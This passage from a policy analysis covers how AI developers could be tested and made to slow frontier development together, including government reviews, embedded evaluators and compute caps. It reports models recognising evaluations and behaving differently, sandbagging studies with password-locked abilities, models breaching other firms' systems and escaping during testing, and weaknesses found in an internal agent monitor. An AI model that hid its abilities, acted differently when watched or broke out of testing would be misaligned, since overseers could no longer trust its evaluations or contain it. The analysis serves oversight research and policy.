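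More tests confirmed the suspicion, and on September 1 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it in phases (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

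The alarming result led to a four-week delay, new safeguards and then a release. That may have been reasonable, if the safeguards were good. But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided when its precautions were sufficient, and no rival was obliged to slow down in the meantime. A joint scheme would have to settle who does each of these things, and whether rivals must slow down, before any developer's model failed a test.

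### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process to test how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

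The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners. That release may come some time before the public can use the model. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days of government access, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The final text rules out using the order to create a mandatory license or preclearance requirement.

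Some models will escape review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The NSA seems to want wider coverage. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a top official there said the agency wanted access to "all" models.

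The order's benchmarks also measure only hacking, while much of the case for slowing down rests on recursive self-improvement. A model could be excellent at designing its successor and still fall below the NSA's threshold. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes mandatory outside tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Only the tests of automated research would directly measure whether the acceleration developers fear has begun.

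A secret threshold does little to help companies coordinate. A developer can learn whether its own model is covered, but not how close its rivals are, and it can't plan a joint response around a level it doesn't know. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have long used published thresholds, such as the key lengths of encryption products, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The same arrangement could work for AI. Officials could publish the kind of attack that counts as dangerous but keep the test itself secret, since developers might otherwise train their models to beat it.

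The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related objection that the NSA director both sets and applies the standard, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money.

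The order does not specify what happens after a bad result or when the 30 days end. De Mooy proposes that the developer be free to release the model at the deadline unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. This would help the company under review plan, but it would not slow down other developers, because the order has no provisions for them when a competitor's model crosses the threshold.

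Even a government review of every model before release might not slow progress much. If a company finishes a new model every three months and the government holds each one for 30 days, customers get each model a month later, but they still get one every three months, and the company can train the next while it waits. To reduce the rate of progress, the response to a test has to restrict training.

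### Whether voluntary review has become approval

On June 12, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The shutdown lasted nineteen days by De Mooy's count. During that period, on June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the administration's request. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch on July 8.

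On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes an involuntary system of preapproval. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the framework an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. OpenAI could probably have refused the June request, since the order created no duty to comply, but refusing would have been a considerable risk.

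The evidence from the autumn is weaker. The White House finished its framework in early August and shared it only with participating companies. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still called the system de facto licensing and said that nobody outside knew which models it covers. But OpenAI's policy explains the delay to Astra, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17 in its coding tool, its developer service and ChatGPT Work all at once, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The simultaneous launch does not show whether a confidential government review came first.

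The administration used export controls to hold back two companies' models in June. The public evidence from September to early December does not establish that developers need its permission for each release, but they may well act as if they do, since the government could use those controls again.

Neither intervention did much to help developers slow down together. Each applied to one company and left its rivals free to continue, so it changed who was ahead without clearly slowing developers as a group. A developer that expects such an intervention has a reason to understate what its model can do, particularly in a voluntary system where it decides whether to ask for a review.

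### Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

Another part of the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was already testing models by agreement before the order. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

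This arrangement with five developers looks a little like Alaga and Schuett's single auditor. CAISI could in principle give every company the same test and tell all of them when one model crosses a set threshold. But the agreements provide for access and testing, not a joint response, and Meta is not among the five. Developers would also need to see the results to coordinate on them, and in June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while officials carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

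The UK government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also depends on companies' cooperation and cannot block a release. In 2024, it and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch and published their findings. The UK institute's results have remained more visible than CAISI's.

Recent test results would have been very useful to companies considering a joint pause. The institute's hardest cyber range is a simulated corporate network with strong defenses, in which a model must find new ways to attack. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the version OpenAI launched to selected partners in June, failed every run. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2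 Astra completed all 12.

Those first two launches were ten weeks apart. If developers had agreed to pause when a model could complete the range, they would have had almost no warning before a model could complete it nearly every time. They would need to set the threshold well below the ability they fear, test repeatedly during training, or both. They would also need a harder test by now, because a success rate cannot rise above 100% even if the next model is better.

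### False alarms

An automatic pause needs a test that is right most of the time, but even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. If developers build 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, and the test is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and safe models, it would flag 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones.

| | Test flags the model | Test clears the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
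| **Dangerous** | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **Safe** | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| **Total** | 28 | 172 | 200 |

The test flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models. It also flags 10% of the 190 safe ones, which is 19, so only 9 of the 28 flagged models, or 32%, are dangerous. The share is this low because safe models are so much more common. If half of the 200 models were dangerous, the same test would flag 90 dangerous models and 10 safe ones, so 90% of the flagged models would be dangerous.

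Suppose each flag stops every developer for four weeks, about as long as OpenAI delayed Astra. The 28 pauses would total 112 weeks, 76 of them because of false alarms. If the 200 models appear over four years and the pauses don't overlap, the whole industry would be paused for more than half of that time. Companies would probably leave such an agreement or look for ways to pass the test.

Pausing after one flag can still be rational. With a 9 in 28 chance that the danger is real, a pause is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than about 3.1 times (28 ÷ 9) its cost. Someone who expects a dangerous model to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage might easily accept a pause that someone who thinks the likely damage is small would reject, even if they agree on every number in the table.

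A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. It would confirm about 8 of the 9 dangerous models that the first test flagged, but only about 2 of the 19 safe ones. Developers would then make about 10 long pauses, 8 of them justified, though they would miss 2 dangerous models instead of 1. A sensible agreement might therefore start with a pause of a few days after any flag and extend it only if a different team gets the same result using different methods, since a second test that repeats the first one's mistakes adds nothing.

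All of this arithmetic depends on knowing the error rate. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on its framework for managing AI risk, says that regulation needs scientifically valid measurement. For a test of dangerous capability, that means evidence that the score predicts what the model can do outside the test, that another laboratory would get a similar score, and that the testers know how often they are wrong. The 90% in the example is invented, and nobody has 200 models already known to be safe or dangerous on which to measure the real figure. A regulator that ordered companies to stop work based on an unvalidated score would also have trouble defending the order in court.

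### What tests miss

A model that recognizes a test can behave differently during it, so tests may be worst at catching dangerous models. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that same year, Anthropic suppressed some of the model's internal signals of suspecting a test, and the model then misbehaved more in some scenarios. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by a panel of experts, found that models more commonly distinguished tests from real use than before.

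Suppose that half of the dangerous models in the example recognize the test and hide what they can do. The test then catches four or five of the dangerous models and still flags 19 safe ones. A second test would not catch the models that hid if they recognized it too.

Testers can also fail to draw out a model's abilities. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide specific abilities unless given a password. The models did this because researchers had told or trained them to, so the experiments show only that a model with a high ability can get a low score. A developer that wanted to avoid a pause could prompt or train its model to do the same.

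More often, the tester probably lacks the time or the right tools. Davidson and colleagues found that many cheap additions after training, such as better prompts or access to other software, raised scores as much as using five times the training compute would (*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, 2023). A model that is safe when the government tests it may therefore become dangerous when a user gives it better tools. De Mooy adds that agents working together can have abilities no single model has, while current rules set duties for individual models.

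Small numbers of runs leave a lot of uncertainty too. If a model fails all 12 attempts at a cyber range, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker can keep trying, and a model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Officials would be wrong to conclude from a few failed runs that a model cannot do the task. More runs could correct that mistake, if the developer gave officials enough time and computing power.

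Better tests would still come too late if they happened only just before release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the model whose escape led OpenAI to pause its training was still unreleased. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August, Meta became the third major developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Testing gave these models the opportunity to cause harm, so a government that wants to test for hacking also needs a secure place to do it.

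A test just before release also comes after the developer has used the model internally, which is the use that matters most for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published at the model's launch, has separate sections on internal deployment and on tests of the model's ability to improve AI. That information would help a slowdown more if rivals or officials had it earlier. Executive Order 14409 lets a developer ask the government to assess a model that is still under development, but the developer decides whether and when to ask.

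## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

A developer could secretly break a promise to slow down and still appear to keep it. It could space out its releases and pass every test of its released models while training a much stronger successor and using it for research. People testing only the released models would see slow progress. To find out whether the company has slowed down, someone has to look at its training runs and what its unreleased models are doing.

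An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems and records. Amodei called such evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to pace development. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company behavior that a model's test scores don't measure, such as whether monitoring covers all internal use and what staff do when a model acts strangely.

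### How bank examiners work

Amodei cites banking as a precedent. Agencies such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have long kept teams of examiners on site at the largest American banks. The examiners read internal risk reports, meet managers, pick parts of the bank's business for closer study, and give the bank a list of problems to fix. If the bank doesn't fix them, the agency can take formal action.

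Examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose its examiners or make them leave. Their agency can order a bank to stop a practice, remove its executives, and impose fines of more than $2 million a day for the worst violations. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years.

Bank examiners still miss problems or act on them too slowly. In 2012, roughly 110 examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase while its traders in London lost more than $6 billion on positions that the examiners had not properly investigated. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners saw trouble coming but were slow to force changes, and the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023.

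### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report. METR publishes its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them, but the company can require METR to remove some sensitive information, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

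Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money. METR is funded by donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*, so displeasing any one developer probably would not threaten its funding. METR does accept free use of Anthropic's models for its work.

Four days after Amodei proposed the idea, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. More hiring would help with the staff shortage, but Anthropic could still revoke METR's authority, because METR works there by Anthropic's consent.

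A developer that threw out its evaluators would at least alarm its rivals, if they heard about it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot in which several companies approved what METR disclosed about them and could withdraw silently. Those terms may have helped METR recruit companies to a first experiment. In a slowdown agreement they would be a serious flaw, because a company could remove the evaluators just before it began to cheat. The agreement would need to require immediate notice to every party when any developer restricts or ends an evaluator's access.

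### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice.
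- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

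Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role "seems a lot like" contract work. None of the four assignments is to measure how quickly OpenAI is improving its models.

The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. Transluce describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses, and it can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

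OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board committee will receive the full findings, so a few directors may learn of a problem with an unreleased model. A rival deciding whether to slow down would not learn of it, although it most needs to know about internal models.

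| | Examiners at a national bank | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basis for access** | Federal law | Anthropic's consent | A six-week agreement |
| **Payment** | Banks pay fees to the agency | None, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| **Publication** | Examination reports are confidential | METR publishes after any redactions | Transluce publishes after any redactions, and only about released models |
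| **Power to punish** | Orders, fines, removal of executives | None | None |
| **Who can end it** | Congress, by changing the law | Anthropic | Either side, by not renewing it |

Bank examiners can work in secret because they can make a bank change without publicity. An AI evaluator can only put pressure on a company by publishing its findings, so redactions weaken it far more than they would a bank examiner. The terms for Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes partly address this by barring OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

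OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before findings are published, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That delay is sensible when the finding is a security hole that hackers could use, but when the finding is that a company has broken a slowdown agreement, it only gives the company longer to pull ahead.

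### The White House Accord

Between Anthropic's promise in September and its announcement in October, the federal government endorsed outside evaluation without requiring it. On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump adopted "Super Intelligence" as the administration's new name for AI by executive order that day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He met executives from companies including SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*.

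Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Internal controls are a company's own rules and checks, audits show whether staff follow them, and a board can make executives answer for the results. These measures could help directors discover that a research team had started a dangerous training run without telling them, but competitors would still learn nothing. The part of the Accord useful for informing competitors is a pledge, which Anthropic mentions, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

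The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026), and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

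OpenAI presented its November pilots as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but thinks the pilots fall well short of what Altman promised on September 12. If both judgments are right, a developer can satisfy the Accord without letting its evaluators see most of what an employee sees.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem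 was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A researcher who tells an evaluator something sensitive can break a company's information policy while giving the evaluator information they need. Whether that counts as misconduct depends on what the evaluator has a right to hear. OpenAI decided this itself, whereas in banking the law decides it. Bank examiners can see everything, and a bank may not punish an employee for telling its regulator about a possible violation.

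The November agreements set clearer but quite restrictive rules. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees may speak freely with Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

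An employee on the approved list now has some protection, because nobody can easily call an authorized conversation a breach of trust. But an employee who knows about a secret training run may not be on the list, and would then have to notify OpenAI before telling Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

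California's SB 53 probably wouldn't fill the gap, because its whistleblower protections don't cover what an employee tells an outside evaluator such as METR or Apollo.

### What evaluators can verify about pace

METR has already tried to measure how fast a frontier developer is improving its models. Between August 12 and October 29, its staff spent the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees' time working inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times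 as fast.

Much of the evidence came from an index that combines scores on many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

If developers had agreed to limit progress to 1.5 times the old rate, the central estimate of 1.9 would exceed the limit, but the confidence interval reaches down to it, and some of the alternative analyses would put Anthropic comfortably below it. Anthropic could deny a breach in good faith, and a rival could cite the same report as proof of cheating. An agreement that depends on measuring the speed of progress would need much better measurements than these, or a limit far from the speed companies want to go.

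AI's contribution to the speed-up is even harder to measure. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. If the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2, that means AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. Knowing AI's share would help anyone trying to limit recursive self-improvement, but METR considers its estimate substantially uncertain.

The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate worry in a race, but a company with something to hide could also use it as an excuse. METR was still able to state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing.

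Even a heavily redacted report can correct a company's own account. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read, and allowed that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to NPR, METR's findings on the speedup prompted calls for new regulation.

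Evaluators could verify some other promises more easily than a rate of progress. For example, the AI Futures Project proposes leaving only about 5% of compute for building better models. A company running 100,000 chips for 30 days uses 72 million chip-hours, of which 3.6 million could go to that work. An evaluator with access to the software that assigns jobs to chips could add up the hours. The software's records would also clearly show a large training run or the use of an unreleased model for research, which would matter if the agreement required a waiting period before such use.

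A company could still cheat by labeling capability work as safety research, so the evaluator would have to read some of the code as well as count the hours. It could also rent chips elsewhere through another firm, which an evaluator inside its offices might not see. Discoveries that let a company train a better model with the same compute would not appear in the totals. The records may also be unreliable. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

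METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI suggests how evaluators could build trust between rivals. If the two companies agreed on a limit, METR could in principle tell each whether the other was complying, without revealing how the other trains its models. Current contracts do not provide for this. The role would also make METR a very attractive target for spies. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

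### What a legal mandate would add

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among its five principles for federal legislation, and one proposed bill would have the government embed its own evaluators. A mandate would apply to developers that never volunteered and stop companies from cutting off evaluators who became inconvenient. It could also make lying to evaluators an offense and protect employees who spoke to them.

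The law could also make companies more candid by letting them show evaluators confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from people who sue them. Banks already have this protection when they share such advice with their regulators. A developer that shared it with a nonprofit evaluator might lose that right. California is suing OpenAI, so the company's lawyers have good reason to keep such advice from evaluators.

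A mandate would matter most if it came with penalties. Evaluators would make breaches more likely to be noticed, so smaller fines could deter them. At present the penalty is whatever a company loses through bad publicity, which may be small if its newest model is the best on the market.

Congress would have to change the banking rules on disclosure before applying them to AI developers. Banks' examination reports are confidential, partly because news of a bad one could start a run on the bank. For AI developers, the law would have to let evaluators see nearly everything and require the authority to announce quickly, by name, which companies were keeping to the limit.

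## Legal limits on pace and orders to halt

An evaluator can report that a company is moving too fast only if someone has set a limit, and the report changes little unless the company faces consequences for breaking it. A law could establish both the limit and the consequences. It could limit the pace of development for every frontier developer, or let an official issue a *halting order*, a legally binding instruction to stop training, using or releasing a model.

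Orders to halt are better suited to emergencies than to slowing a whole industry. An order usually binds one company while its rivals carry on, as they did in June when export controls ended public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A legal limit on the pace of development is much harder to write, but it binds rivals too, so companies that comply don't fall behind each other.

### What officials could limit

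Lawmakers could limit the pace of AI development by restricting what goes into a model, what the model can do, how much of the research AI performs, or how often a company releases new models.

| Limit on | How officials could measure it | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of chips, their speed and the hours they run | Split one large run into several smaller ones |
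| Measured capability | Scores on agreed tests | Train the model to do badly on them, or avoid testing it |
| AI's share of research | Staff time and the records of AI agents | Have people approve work they haven't read |
| Time between releases | Launch dates | Keep the new model for internal use, or call it an update |

Compute is fairly easy to count. If a company uses 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second but does useful work 40% of the time, the run comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Officials can check these figures against purchase records and electricity bills. But if the law capped each run at 10²⁶ operations, the company could train four specialist models with a quarter of the compute each and then join them, so someone would have to decide when several runs count as one.

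A limit on capability would directly address what people worry about, but capability has no natural unit. A model that moves from 40% to 80% on a test isn't clearly twice as capable, and it can't double its score again however much it improves. Evaluators sometimes instead measure tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A law could let that length double no more than once a year. Such a rule would have the usual problems of testing, and a company close to its limit would have a good reason not to look for undiscovered abilities.

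A limit on releases is the simplest to enforce, because launch dates are public, but it is probably the least useful. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and released GPT-6.2 eleven weeks later. Under a rule of one new model every six months, its lawyers would have argued that GPT-6.2 was an update. Even if they had lost, researchers inside the company could have used the model throughout the delay.

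### How much time a compute cap buys

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute in the largest training runs grows 2.5-fold a year and that a cap cuts this to 1.5-fold. Compute that grows by a factor of g each year increases a hundredfold in log 100 ÷ log g years. That takes 5.0 years without the cap and 11.4 years with it, a delay of more than six years.

Companies also find better methods, which get more capability out of the same compute. *Effective compute* is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year without the cap (2.5 × 3) and 4.5-fold with it (1.5 × 3). The same hundredfold gain then takes 2.3 years without the cap and 3.1 years with it, so the cap now delays it by about nine months.

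| Yearly gain in efficiency | Hundredfold gain without the cap | Hundredfold gain with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 years | 11.4 years |
| Threefold | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |
| Tenfold | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| Threefold, but only twofold under the cap | 2.3 years | 4.2 years |

The tenfold case is roughly the scenario people fear from recursive self-improvement, in which AI finds better methods so quickly that a compute cap delays progress by only about three months. The cap would therefore be least effective in the case where its supporters most want it to work.

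The last row gives more reason for hope. Researchers need compute to try out new methods, so a cap on all the compute a company uses for research might slow efficiency gains as well as training. If it cut those gains from threefold to twofold a year, it would add nearly two years. This is a reason to limit total research compute, as the AI Futures Project's 5% allowance would, rather than the size of the largest run. How much efficiency gains would slow is a guess, since some of the best ideas may need few experiments.

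Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, a company could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in three years with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold in California's and New York's laws. A lower threshold would cover that model, but also many harmless ones. Zvi made that complaint in *RTFB* about an earlier model bill, which would have classed any system trained with 10²⁴ operations as at least "medium" concern.

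### Limits on AI that does AI research

A law aimed at recursive self-improvement could reserve some of the research for people. Suppose AI does a share s of a company's research and does it k times as fast as people would, while people do the rest at their old speed. If the two kinds of work can't overlap, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k).

When AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research goes about 3.6 times as fast overall. If AI did its 80% a thousand times as fast, research would still go just under 5 times as fast, because people would take as long as ever to do their 20%. If AI did all of the work at that speed, research would go a thousand times as fast. In this simple model, even a small share of human work limits the acceleration however capable the AI is, so the regulator doesn't need to know its capability. A company could raise the limit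 by hiring more people or by letting the AI work ahead while they caught up.

The share of research done by AI would be difficult to measure. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June, but that doesn't mean it was doing 80% of the research, since people still chose many of the experiments and judged the results. A company could also meet a quota by having its staff approve hundreds of AI decisions an hour. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The framework called for CAISI to develop them later with the companies it would be measuring.

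Making companies wait before they use a new model to develop the next one requires less measurement. A company that trains a new model every three months and uses it immediately goes through four generations a year. With the nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project suggests, it would go through one. If each generation is 1.5 times as capable as the last, the yearly gain falls from about fivefold to 1.5-fold. Evaluators would mainly have to check which models the researchers were using. The obvious way to cheat is to extract research ideas from the new model under the guise of testing, so the rule would need to limit what testers could do with the results.

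### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three detailed proposals to consider. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The FRONTIER Act first appeared in July and has since been revised by Trahan, who had worked with Obernolte on the June draft to preempt state laws.

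*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE | MONITOR | Revised FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
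| **Before release** | The model must meet government safety standards | The developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| **Power to block a model** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Direct limits on pace** | Yes | No | No |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. As recently as September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine a power to block unsafe models with preemption of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

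MONITOR's license to release a model does little about how the company uses the model before release, though its licensing system sounds the strictest. SAFE's government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, including models that developers use only to build their successors.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face might have had a straightforward claim against OpenAI for the July break-in. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version of FRONTIER relied on civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches.

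### How a halting order would work

The July version of FRONTIER set out a halting procedure in some detail. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophe was close to California's. The procedure had several steps:

- The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.
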